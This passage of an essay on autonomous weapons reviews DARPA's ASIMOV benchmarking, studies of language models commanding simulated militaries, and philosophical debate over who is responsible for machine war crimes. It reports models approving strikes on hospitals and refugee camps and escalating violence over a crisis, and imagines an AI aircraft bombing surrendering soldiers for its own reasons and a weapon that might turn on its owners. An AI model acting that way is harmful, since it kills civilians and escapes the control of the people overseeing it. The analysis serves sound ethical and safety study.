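Scenarios are the easiest to get, since software can generate tens of thousands of them. But ten thousand versions of one street in different weather may test a system less thoroughly than ten different streets would. People also have to think of details to include, such as the school bell.

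The standard of correct action is harder to establish, and DARPA assumes it in setting its targets. The repeatability target measures how often a benchmark returns the "correct" level, but DARPA's worked example measures how often it returns the same level. If 30 of 50 nearly identical scenarios get the same score, repeatability is 60%. A benchmark could therefore return the same wrong level every time and still be perfectly repeatable. To know whether a readiness level is correct, someone must already know how the weapon should have acted, and for proportionality the law's only standard is the judgment of a reasonable commander.

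Suppose ten military lawyers consider a proposed bombing of the launcher, with people in the house next door. Six call it lawful and four call it excessive. If testers score by the majority view, a weapon gets full marks for bombing and none for holding fire, although four of the ten lawyers think the bombing would be a crime. If testers leave out disputed cases, the test excludes the ones that most require judgment.

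They could also count some errors as worse than others. Let a wrongful attack cost k points and a wrongful failure to attack cost 1, and treat the lawyers' votes as probabilities. The expected costs are then

attack: 0.4 × k

hold fire: 0.6 × 1

Attacking scores better only if 0.4k < 0.6, or k < 1.5. Somebody therefore has to decide whether unlawfully killing the neighbours is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly sparing the launcher before anyone can mark the answer. The method also assumes that the lawyers are estimating a fact that some of them have got wrong. If they instead give different weight to civilian lives, there is no such fact, and the vote only records how many lawyers hold each view.

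### Weights calculated from simulations

Akay and colleagues tried to reduce the need for a person to choose such weights during testing. They scored two kinds of situation in which an army might use an autonomous weapon, one where protecting its own forces matters most and one that is ethically more complex. Each has a value for force protection (15 and 8) and one for proportionality (4 and 10). The total is

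w₁ × force protection + w₂ × proportionality

They calculated the weights in three ways, using invented data:

| Source of the weights | w₁ | w₂ | Force protection situation | Ethically complex situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the spread of results | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Each measure compared with the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Gap between the results and an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

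The last method reverses the recommendation. Akay and colleagues took this as a sign that human judgment needs to be part of the process. But that method gives proportionality a weight of 0.93 because the simulated results for proportionality differed more from what the expert expected, not because the expert thought it important.

Their basic principle, that a measure which hardly varies should count for less, is also questionable. It would give casualties less weight if they were high in every scenario. That makes sense for choosing between options, because a harm they all share doesn't help distinguish them. But it would be a bad way to decide whether to attack at all, since every available attack may kill too many people.

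Akay and colleagues also assume that acceptable measures of the ethical qualities involved already exist, and they leave measuring proportionality to future work. People therefore still have to make the same moral choices that they made for Arkin's governor, even when a formula sets the weights.

### The commander's wishes and the ethical score

DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" of the programme. Commander's intent is the purpose of an operation and the result the commander wants, which subordinates are supposed to pursue even when the plan breaks down. It usually doesn't conflict with the law, because most commanders want their forces to obey the law.

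But suppose a commander wants the launcher destroyed by noon, and the only way is to bomb the courtyard while the house is full. A weapon that bombs would score well on following the commander's intent and badly on proportionality, while a weapon that waits would do the reverse. Averaging the two scores could rate them equally. Treating the law as a threshold would be better, because obedience could not then make up for an unlawful attack. DARPA's requirement that benchmarks respect the laws of war suggests this approach, but its solicitation leaves contractors to propose how to weight the parts of a score.

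A threshold still wouldn't cover restraint that goes beyond the law. A soldier who can't bring himself to shoot an enemy bathing in a river may be showing moral judgment, but a weapon that held its fire would lose marks for ignoring its commander's intent. If ASIMOV's scores heavily reward following that intent, a high score might mainly mean that the weapon obeys its commander and the law. Armies have good reason to want that, but it is less than moral judgment.

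### Language models as commanders

Researchers have meanwhile tested language models on military decisions directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to command one side. They measured how often a model mentioned a legal limit that applied, how often its plan respected that limit, and how often it refused to answer. The figures are percentages:

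| Model | Mentioned the limit | Respected the limit | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4 | 92.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1 | 88.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 | 85.0 | 10.3 |
| Three large open models | 70.1 to 78.3 | 75.6 to 82.2 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Three small models | 25.4 to 30.2 | 31.0 to 38.5 | 0.7 to 1.5 |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. The leading models mostly made subtle mistakes about proportionality, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals, apparently without taking their legal protection into account.

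The small models matter most for weapons because a weapon may have to carry its model on board. Li and colleagues ran them on a laptop and then compressed them to save memory, as a weapon's designers might. At the strongest compression, the models stayed within the limits only 7.5% to 14.5% of the time and still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to decide.

These results give some support to the claim that lawful targeting requires general intelligence. The most capable models obeyed the law far more often, whereas in *MoReBench*, models that were better at mathematics and coding were not reliably better at moral reasoning. But the small models also made very poor tactical decisions, so they may simply have failed to understand the situation. A narrow system trained for one kind of attack might do better than they did.

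Li and colleagues also tested the models with less reliable reports. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for tactical quality with full information, but 0.48 when 40% of the tactical details conflicted with other reports. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict instead of becoming more cautious, even though the law requires caution in cases of doubt.

Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, including one for proportionality that drew on past cases. Three language models, which were also among the nine that Li and colleagues were testing, then applied the checklists and voted on whether each plan was lawful. In a check on 27 scenarios, five models using the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average. Without the checklists, agreement fell to 71.1%, and the models wrongly classified a fifth of the lawful decisions as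 unlawful.

This makes the small gaps at the top of the table hard to trust, but not the huge gap between large and small models. It also shows how much of the legal judgment came from the people who wrote the checklists. Because the comparison was with the experts' consensus, the scores don't show where reasonable lawyers might differ.

### Wargames that grow more violent

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises to see how models behave as a crisis goes on, which a single question can't show. The simulations adapted an experiment that Rivera and colleagues had designed to measure escalation. In each crisis, one model played all six nations for 14 turns, choosing three actions per nation per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, and five of those hit purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

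| Model | Crises with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | About one in six | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About one in three | 1.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two in three | 3.47 |

Each crisis involves 252 choices (six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns), so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. But the law prohibits attacks on hospitals even when they are rare.

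The models also chose more harmful strikes in later turns. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks. The average figure for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A weapon or adviser that looked safe at the start of a crisis might therefore be less safe a week later.

Drinkall cautions that half the options were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and that there were no human players for comparison. The models are also older than the ones Li and colleagues tested. Without human players, the experiment can't support or refute Arkin's claim that machines could behave better than soldiers, but it shows that a model can choose to attack a refugee camp without anyone asking it to break the law.

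### What developers will allow

Li and colleagues concluded that current models aren't ready to make tactical decisions unsupervised. Companies that build such models have still been selling them to the military. Drinkall writes that OpenAI, Google and Meta dropped earlier bans on military use, and that in mid-2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Human Rights Watch took the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards.

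A company's refusal is weaker evidence about reliability than a published error rate, since the company may have moral or commercial reasons to refuse as well as technical ones. This refusal also covered only fully autonomous weapons. It would not apply to a model that recommends targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer had only a few seconds to decide and little reason to doubt the machine.

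## Sparrow's argument that no one could be held responsible

A weapon could pass every test that DARPA's contractors devise and still commit a war crime. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that if the weapon were autonomous enough, we could not fairly blame anyone for the crime, and that it would therefore be wrong to send such weapons to war.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that learn from experience, have something like beliefs and desires, and act on them in ways their makers can't fully predict. He excluded the cruise missiles and torpedoes of the time, which he thought raised no new ethical questions.

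### The aircraft and the surrendering soldiers

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI finds a column of enemy soldiers who pose no threat. They have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender, but the aircraft bombs them anyway.

The aircraft did not malfunction. It recognised the surrender, its orders were clear, and it knew what the bombs would do. It also had a reason. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it meant to frighten other enemy troops who were watching, or it was avenging robots that the enemy had destroyed. None of these could justify the attack, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

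Because the sensors worked and the error was in the decision, investigators can't look for an answer in who built or tested a faulty sensor, as they could if one had mistaken a white flag for a rifle.

Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. The rules of war would also do little good in practice if nobody could be prosecuted for breaking them. He accepts that some accidents are no one's fault, so a weapon fails his condition only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

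### The programmer, the officer and the machine

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army took on the risk by using it. More importantly, Sparrow argues, a machine that learns may act on its experience as much as on its original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

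Armies prefer to blame the officer who ordered the mission. Shells sometimes land off target, and we hold the officer who ordered the barrage responsible because she accepted that risk. Sparrow agrees that the same reasoning would apply to an autonomous weapon if it were autonomous only in the sense of being hard to predict. But armies want these weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well. If the aircraft really chose to bomb the prisoners, the officer's orders influenced that choice without determining it, and a court that convicted her would be punishing her for a decision she didn't control.

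The last candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. We could lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered and we took its suffering as seriously as a person's. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged it if we later found out that another aircraft had dropped the bombs. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. One that did would be a person in the moral sense, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person's life at risk.

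Some people would ask less of a machine and hold it responsible if it could understand blame and correct itself. That ability might make the aircraft safer, but it would give the dead soldiers' families little beyond a correction to the machine's behavior.

Sparrow also considers whether a person could approve every attack. He thinks this would avoid the problem for a while, but that armies would come under pressure to stop requiring approval. Air combat may become too fast for people, enemies can jam the radio link, and a country whose weapons had to wait for approval would be at a disadvantage against one whose weapons didn't. The problem can also return with a person in charge. If a fighter pilot fires at an icon that a computer has wrongly marked as hostile, it's unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

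### Why the machine's own reasoning matters

Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that an autonomous agent's actions come from its own ends, so nobody else can be responsible for them. The more an aircraft's decision to bomb is its own, the weaker the case for blaming any person. But better reasoning doesn't make the aircraft any easier to punish, because it could still feel nothing. Sparrow therefore expects a range of machines that are too independent for us to blame their users but not enough like people for us to blame the machines themselves.

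Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices, which his commander doesn't control, but he doesn't understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow says that nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians.

The comparison with child soldiers shows that something can make choices without being responsible for them, but it doesn't clearly show that the adults aren't responsible. Most people would blame the man who gave the child the rifle, and might blame him more than they would blame a commander of adults, because he left a deadly choice to someone who couldn't make it properly. If the child then shot a family, blaming the man only for recruiting a child would seem much too lenient.

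### Matthias on machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who later criticised Arkin's governor, had introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. As Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) summarise his argument in *The Accountability Horizon*, people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict it, and no one can predict, even in principle, what a machine that keeps learning will do. His argument covers many more machines than Sparrow's, since a program can learn without having desires or choosing anything. It is also easier to answer, because Sparrow's own point about artillery applies to it. An officer can't predict where a stray shell will land, but she knows that shells stray, and we blame her if she fires them into a crowded town.

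### Blame shared between soldiers and commanders

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman rejects Sparrow's claim that nobody else is responsible for an autonomous agent's actions. Soldiers fight for the ends of a political community rather than their own, so on Sparrow's strict account no soldier has ever acted autonomously. Yet we blame soldiers for their crimes, and often blame their commanders too.

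Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl and killed her family. The army had waived Green's criminal record to let him enlist. At a screening for combat stress, he said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He told his battalion commander too, but his unit kept him on duty. Green was fully to blame for what he did, and his superiors were to blame for leaving him in a position to do it. Schieman thinks a capable weapon without moral understanding is like Green in one respect: its commander has to judge whether it is fit to kill at all.

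This works well for the surrender case if there were warning signs. Suppose the aircraft had attacked surrendering troops in several simulations, and an officer who had seen the results sent it to a front where many enemy troops were surrendering. She would deserve a lot of blame, however freely the aircraft chose. The law of command responsibility is based on a similar idea.

But suppose the aircraft had accepted every surrender in ten thousand simulations and two hundred missions before it bombed the column, so nobody had ignored a warning. Schieman would still hold the commander responsible, because in war her competence matters morally as well as her knowledge and intentions. He answers the complaint that this is unfair to commanders with "so much the worse for fairness". He thinks the commander should assume that the machine understands less than it appears to, and give it narrower tasks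 than it seems able to handle. He compares this to letting teenagers drive and work before they are legally adults.

That reply accepts one side of Sparrow's dilemma, which is that we can always blame the officer but risk treating her unjustly. The injustice may be smaller than he thought. An officer who sends out a bomber that learns may not foresee this crime, but she knows the bomber might do something nobody foresaw. If that was an unreasonable risk to take with other people's lives, it's fair to blame her for taking it. If the risk was reasonable, the bombing starts to resemble the accidents that Sparrow tolerates, except that the aircraft did it on purpose. Because of that difference, part of the gap remains. Green and his superiors were each to blame for their own part, but nobody deserves Green's kind of blame for what the aircraft did.

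Schieman denies that responsibility is missing, because he regards the aircraft as a sophisticated tool. He points to the Captor, a US Navy mine that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Commanders controlled the killing by deciding where and when to lay the mines, which worked because the Captor did only one thing. An aircraft is harder to restrict this way without giving up the flexibility that made it worth sending.

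### Miller's account of joint responsibility

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) explains what it means to share responsibility. On his account, people act jointly when each does a part to achieve an end that they all have and that each has only because the others do. In his example, a soldier sees a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, together with the others, for the man's death, and the analysts' responsibility doesn't reduce the operator's.

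Miller thinks a machine that replaced the analysts would not share the responsibility, because machines can't recognise moral reasons or act on them. But he denies that this creates a moral gap. Leaders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and used it anyway are responsible if it does something terrible. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

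The surrender case fits this account less well than the drone strike does. The drone crew all wanted the man with the bomb dead, whereas the people behind the aircraft jointly intended to defeat an enemy unit and none of them intended to kill prisoners. They are jointly responsible for using a weapon that might kill prisoners, which is closer to recklessness than to murder.

Miller also proposes closing gaps in responsibility by creating new duties. An army could make it someone's job to watch the aircraft and stop it if necessary. If that person saw the white flags in time and did nothing, they would be partly to blame for the deaths. Miller would ban weapons that no person can override, and finds it very hard to see why anyone would design one. Sparrow had already given two reasons for doing so, the speed of combat and the jamming of radio links.

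One of Miller's own cases shows how little an override may add. An operator could physically stop the weapon but has no time to make an informed judgment about whether she should. Miller thinks that using the weapon might still be justified, for instance if the attack it prevented would kill a huge number of civilians. The commanders who decided to deploy it would then be responsible. That view is reasonable, but like Schieman's, it bases responsibility on the commanders' decision to take the risk and hardly at all on the operator's ability to override the weapon.

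### Accepting the blame in advance

Another way to make blame fair is for someone to accept it in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for the weapons' actions beforehand, even if nothing else connected her to them. In return for this "blank check" responsibility, she would have the prestige of the office that came with it. According to Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard later made a similar proposal, which would allow armies to use autonomous weapons only if someone had accepted responsibility in advance for certain actions by the weapons.

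If a general had signed an agreement to accept responsibility for the killing before the aircraft took off, she could be put on trial and couldn't easily complain that this was unfair. Sparrow's own condition allows this, since one way to meet it is for a person to accept responsibility.

But he also says the relatives are entitled to know the reasons for the deaths. The general can tell them why she let the aircraft fly. She can't defend its decision to bomb men who had surrendered, because she would never have made that decision herself. Her consent doesn't make her guilty either, just as an innocent man doesn't become a murderer by offering to serve a murderer's sentence. The agreement would ensure accountability, but it probably wouldn't create the blameworthiness Sparrow was looking for.

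Having someone volunteer to accept responsibility might still save lives, because a general who expected to stand trial for whatever the aircraft did would have a strong reason to ask how it had been tested with surrendering troops. This only works if the volunteer has real power. A junior operator who types her name into Arkin's responsibility advisor takes on a similar burden, but she may have no say over whether the army uses the weapon. Armies could also make signing a condition of promotion, which would make the consent much less free.

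### Too many people to blame

Schieman's deepest worry is the opposite of Sparrow's, that a great many people could be to blame for what machines do on their behalf. Himmelreich explains a commander's responsibility by her control. He also lists authors who hold developers, politicians or the weapon itself responsible, and others who think responsibility is shared. Bellaby holds that operators remain responsible.

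After the bombing, investigators might find an engineer who left surrenders out of the training data, a tester who noticed the omission but had a deadline, an officer who skimmed the manual and a minister who ignored a critical report. All of them did something wrong, and each can blame the other three. A court might convict several people of negligence but nobody of killing prisoners. Shared fault like this seems much more likely than Sparrow's scenario, in which no one has done anything blameworthy. For the dead soldiers' families, though, four reprimands may feel much the same as having no culprit. Miller suggests that there could be grounds for holding a whole unit or institution criminally liable in such cases, with heavier punishments for commanders than for their subordinates.

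### Whether a gap would rule out the weapon

Even if no one could be held responsible for some deaths, it doesn't follow that armies should do without the weapon. Suppose that human soldiers would unlawfully kill 100 people in a campaign and we could find a culprit for every death, while machines would unlawfully kill 10 people and we could find no culprit for any of them. Sparrow's condition rules out the machines, though nearly all of the 100 would presumably rather live than have someone to blame for their deaths.

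Filler wants the moral burden of killing to stay with the people who decide on the use of force, but points out that refusing to use AI can also be a moral failing if AI would have reduced harm to civilians. Sparrow's best defence is probably the practical one that if commanders could commit crimes through machines and never be prosecuted, they would have less reason to prevent such crimes, and the 10 deaths might rise above 10. This depends on whether commanders could escape blame. The replies are most convincing on that point, because a commander who used the machines to commit crimes would plainly be responsible for them.

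### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that responsibility sometimes can't be fully divided up. Their paper is about any group of people and AI systems that influence one another, such as doctors and a diagnostic program. For each kind of outcome, every member i of the group gets a share of responsibility, ρᵢ. A legitimate way of assigning the shares must satisfy four axioms:

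1. A member gets a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
2. No share is larger than the member's foresight, so ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ. Here κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given what the member did and knew.
3. At least one member's share reaches some minimum, so that the blame isn't spread too thinly to matter.
4. The shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then measure each machine's autonomy in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is how far the machine acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and epistemic autonomy is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. They multiply the two for each machine and call the lowest product in the group Λ. They argue that if people and machines influence one another in a loop, nobody in it can have foresight greater than 1 − Λ, because everyone's predictions depend on machines whose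 reasoning they can't see.

The rest is arithmetic. In a loop with n members, the shares can add up to at most n(1 − Λ). They have to add up to 1, so a legitimate division is possible only if

n(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, or Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n

A commander might instruct an operator, who directs a drone, whose reports change the commander's next instructions. This group has three members, so the limit is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the drone has an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, then Λ = 0.72, which is over the limit. Each member can take a share of at most 0.28, so the three shares total at most 0.84, leaving at least 0.16 that belongs to nobody.

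The 84% includes a share for the drone, because the theorem allows machines to bear responsibility. If Sparrow and Miller are right that machines can't, the two people can bear at most 56% between them, which leaves at least 44% that no one bears.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that better logs don't help, because they don't improve anyone's foresight at the time. Tools that let the supervisor see what the machine believes would help, but they would count as reducing its autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga also checked their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this shows only that the model is consistent with itself.

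### Problems with the axioms

The second axiom is very hard to accept. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The man foresaw the death with a probability of 1/6, so the axiom limits his share of the responsibility to 1/6. Nobody else did anything, so the other five-sixths belongs to no one, even though there is no machine and no loop. Most of us would say he is completely responsible because he had no right to take the risk. An officer who takes an unreasonable risk with an unpredictable weapon is in much the same position.

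The paper's limit on foresight is also doubtful. The commander in the example might know nothing about how the drone will reason and still be 95% sure that it will kill someone, yet the paper caps her foresight at 28%. One of the supporting proofs starts with a term for how likely the outcome was anyway, but the final bound omits it.

Oddly, the formula would also let an army make a more autonomous weapon acceptable by adding people to the loop, because the limit on autonomy rises from 0.5 in a loop of two to 0.9 in a loop of ten. Tibebu and Shemtaga say at one point that smaller loops put fewer systems over the limit, but the opposite is true. At a Λ of 0.9, each of the ten members would have to take exactly a tenth of the responsibility. The third axiom could forbid this, but only if someone set the minimum share above a tenth. Miller would reject the idea of fixed shares, because on his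 account several people can each be responsible for the same death. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that assigning responsibility to groups might avoid their result.

### Whether a chain of command meets the conditions

The theorem doesn't apply to Sparrow's example as he describes it. An officer sends the aircraft and the aircraft drops the bombs, so influence runs in one direction. According to the paper, responsibility can always be divided in such a chain, however autonomous its machines are.

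Armies do contain loops, as when a targeting program learns from which of its suggestions an officer accepts, while she learns from experience which of them to trust. But the proof applies only when nobody outside the loop could have affected the outcome, and this is true of few military strikes. A general who could have cancelled the mission affected the probability that the prisoners would die, so under the first axiom she can bear some of the responsibility, and she may be able to bear whatever responsibility the members of the loop can't. The proof also assumes that the people in the loop behave in fixed ways and that their exchanges with the machines settle into a stable pattern. That is more plausible in an office that reviews targets over several months than in a battle, where the enemy is trying to disrupt the pattern.

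## Bellaby's argument that operators stay responsible but lose control

Sparrow thought that we couldn't fairly blame anyone for the crimes of a sufficiently autonomous weapon. Bellaby, by contrast, thinks people remain responsible for whatever such a weapon does, and he objects to the weapon because they would have to answer for killings they could neither direct nor predict.

Bellaby uses "human operators" to mean everyone from the programmer to the minister. He puts the least blame on the operator in the narrower sense, the person who activates or supervises the weapon.

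### Two machines and two objections

Bellaby distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. A machine acts autonomously if nobody oversees its decisions, even though people built the framework in which it makes them. To have autonomy, it would have to govern itself, which means being able to reflect on its own principles and reject them.

An autonomous drone might look for groups of men who behave like militants. The United States has attacked people on this basis, in what are called signature strikes, without knowing exactly who they were. Programmers can't foresee every pattern of behaviour, so they train the drone on examples and let it extrapolate. Bellaby calls extrapolation a best guess, and it gets less reliable the less a new situation resembles the examples. When the drone attacks, no person has chosen those men or could have predicted that the drone would. But it is still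 working within limits that people gave it, so Bellaby denies that it is a moral agent and thinks people must remain responsible for its attacks, including justified ones.

A machine with autonomy might start from a basic principle such as the right to life, but it could revise that principle, and even its way of reasoning about principles. Bellaby thinks there would be firmer grounds for holding such a machine responsible, but it would have no natural loyalty to the country that built it. If it valued all lives equally, it might conclude that killing its owners would do the least harm overall, or that hunger and global warming mattered more than the war. He considers a weapon that could defy its owners too unreliable to be useful, and he thinks the technology is extremely remote.

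The argument then runs:

1. An autonomous weapon either works within principles that people gave it or can revise those principles itself.
2. If it works within them, it isn't a moral agent, so people bear all the responsibility. If it also learns, they bear it for decisions they don't control.
3. If it can revise them, it might bear responsibility itself, but it might also defy its owners.
4. Armies should therefore not use either kind of machine as a weapon.

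### Duty, knowledge and causation

Bellaby uses three tests, drawn from law, medicine, engineering and the rules of war, to work out who is responsible and how much:

- Duty of care asks whether a person's role obliged her to protect the victims.
- Knowledge asks what she knew, or should have known, about the consequences of her decision.
- Causal involvement asks whether the harm depended on what she did.

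For the duty of care, he cites Donoghue v Stevenson, a British case from 1932. Lord Atkin held that people owe care to anyone their acts affect so closely that they ought to have that person in mind. A general deciding where to send a weapon therefore owes care to the civilians who live there. The knowledge test covers what a person ought to have found out, so an officer who leaves a test report unread can still meet it.

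Programmers have a duty to build in protections such as distinction and proportionality, even if someone orders them not to. Bellaby thinks their responsibility is low if they work carefully, because they can't foresee everything and other people later choose to use the weapon. But it is never zero, since the attack couldn't have happened without them. He regards the soldier who presses the launch button as causally insignificant, because pressing it doesn't influence what the machine then decides. Commanders bear substantial responsibility on all three tests, because they choose whether to use the weapon and against whom, and it is their job to know what it might do. Policymakers decide whether the army has the weapon at all and set the limits on its use, so they carry some of the heaviest blame.

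Bellaby also holds that responsibility is "not carved up" when several people share it. If two guards are both supposed to lock the gate to a minefield, neither does, and a child walks in, each guard is as much to blame as if she had been the only one on duty.

This seems to conflict with his claim that later choices by other people lower the programmer's responsibility. Both can be true if her degree of responsibility depends on her own duty, knowledge and causal role, not on how many others are to blame. If investigators discover that a minister ignored a warning, that increases the minister's blame without changing the programmer's.

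### A strike approved by a moral reasoning module

Suppose an army fits its drones with a module that reviews every proposed attack and permits only those it classifies as lawful and proportionate. At dusk, one of these drones detects four farmers loading long metal irrigation pipes onto a pickup, near a road from which militants have fired rockets. The module misclassifies the men as a rocket crew, finds no civilians nearby and approves an attack that kills all four.

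The programmer had trained the module on footage with almost no farm work in it, and said so in her technical report. The operator launched the drone on orders and had no way to recall it. The commander sent it to a farming district in planting season after reading only the report's summary, which gave the module's accuracy as 97%. The minister had heard about the missing footage at a briefing and still let the army use the module without human approval for each attack.

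| Person | Duty of care | Knowledge | Causal involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | To train and test the module carefully and warn its users | Knew that the footage lacked farm work | Necessary, but other people's choices came in between |
| Operator | To refuse clearly unlawful orders | Knew little beyond her orders | Almost none, according to Bellaby |
| Commander | To the civilians in the district she chose | Should have read the full report | Chose the place and the season |
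| Minister | To everyone the policy would affect | Had heard the warning | Allowed attacks without human approval |

The commander and the minister are the most to blame, and the module's approval doesn't excuse either of them. If the commander says that the module approved the attack, she explains how the mistake happened but doesn't give a reason for sending the drone to that district. A record of the approval, like those that Arkin's design would keep, would mainly help establish who knew what.

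Bellaby's verdict on the operator is less convincing. The farmers would be alive if nobody had pressed the button, even though her pressing it didn't affect how the module classified them. If the point is that another soldier would have pressed it instead, another officer could also have replaced the commander. A better reason to blame the operator less is that she had little knowledge and little authority. Live video and a veto would have given her more of both.

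The tests give less guidance when everyone has been careful. Suppose the footage had included plenty of farm work, the module had passed every test, and it killed the farmers anyway. None of the four people would have known much about the danger. All four would still have had their duties, and three would still have played a real part in causing the deaths, but Bellaby doesn't explain how much blame that leaves.

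### Causes, foresight and feeling

Bellaby says learning moves the decision further from the people responsible for it. This could be a claim about causes, foresight or feelings.

A soldier with a rifle controls where it points and when it fires, but the operator who launched the drone controlled only the launch. She was causally distant from the farmers' deaths because many further steps lay between them and the launch. She was also distant in knowledge because she couldn't foresee whom the drone would kill. And the deaths may have felt less like her own doing than if she had shot the men herself.

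People often have some of these without the others. Someone who drops an unguided bomb from a plane has no control over it once it leaves the aircraft, but may know almost exactly where it will land. Someone who fires a rifle with a bent sight controls every movement but can't tell whom she will hit. An officer who watches a strike on video from another continent may feel that it was her doing even if she had no part in choosing the target, while a gunner on his hundredth mission may feel nothing.

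An opaque weapon can reduce its users' control and foresight. Wood and Rebera imagine a system that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons its users can't see. If a person decides what to do next, she can look at the video, notice that he has no weapon and leave him alone. If the system controls a weapon that fires by itself, nobody may be able to stop the mistake. Its users may also be unable to set sensible limits beforehand, because they don't know which mistakes to guard against.

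But people can often foresee mistakes in general when they can't foresee a particular one, as with artillery shells that stray. Suppose that 1 in 500 of the module's approvals is wrong, that the errors are independent of one another, and that the army expects 1,000 approved attacks. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

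The commander can't say which attack will be wrong, but she has good reason to expect that some will be. Bellaby argues that people would have to take the blame for an action they couldn't reasonably have predicted. That may be true of the attack on the farmers, but it is less true of the campaign as a whole. The figure of one wrong attack in 500 depends on testing the module in similar conditions. In a farming district, a module with little exposure to farm work may be wrong far more often.

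A weaker feeling of authorship doesn't make anyone less responsible, just as a reckless driver isn't excused by feeling that the crash had nothing to do with him. But that weaker feeling could make people less careful, which would be a practical reason to worry about it.

### Blame without control

Bellaby writes that politicians and officers would have to be punished for unjustified harms "as if they had caused them themselves", but in his conclusion he wonders whether people ever could take responsibility for something they no longer control. These claims are hard to reconcile. If blame requires control over the particular decision, nobody can be blamed for the farmers' deaths, which leaves Bellaby with Sparrow's responsibility gap. If blame doesn't require that control, losing it doesn't make the blame unfair.

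One way to resolve this is to separate having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, do this for software agents that act on someone's behalf. In their example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her correspondence, and over a week it turns down so many meetings that a student goes without supervision. She owes the student an answer even if she never saw the individual refusals. She can justify what happened by showing that her instructions were right and the refusals were acceptable, or offer an excuse by admitting that the instructions were inadequate but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

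Baum and colleagues think she has to answer even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions against this kind of harm. A commander has the same chance before she launches a drone, when she can restrict the area, ask for more tests or refuse to use the module. If she took every reasonable precaution and the farmers died anyway, she still owes their families an account of what she did and why. But it would be wrong to punish her as though she had picked the farmers out and shot them.

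This also deals better with luck. Suppose two equally careful commanders use the same module in similar districts. The first commander's drone kills four farmers, and the second's kills only militants. If we punish commanders as if they had caused every unjustified death themselves, we treat the first as a killer and let the second go free, though both made the same decision on the same evidence. On the view of Baum and colleagues, the first commander has more to explain because of her bad luck, but she deserves blame only if she was at fault.

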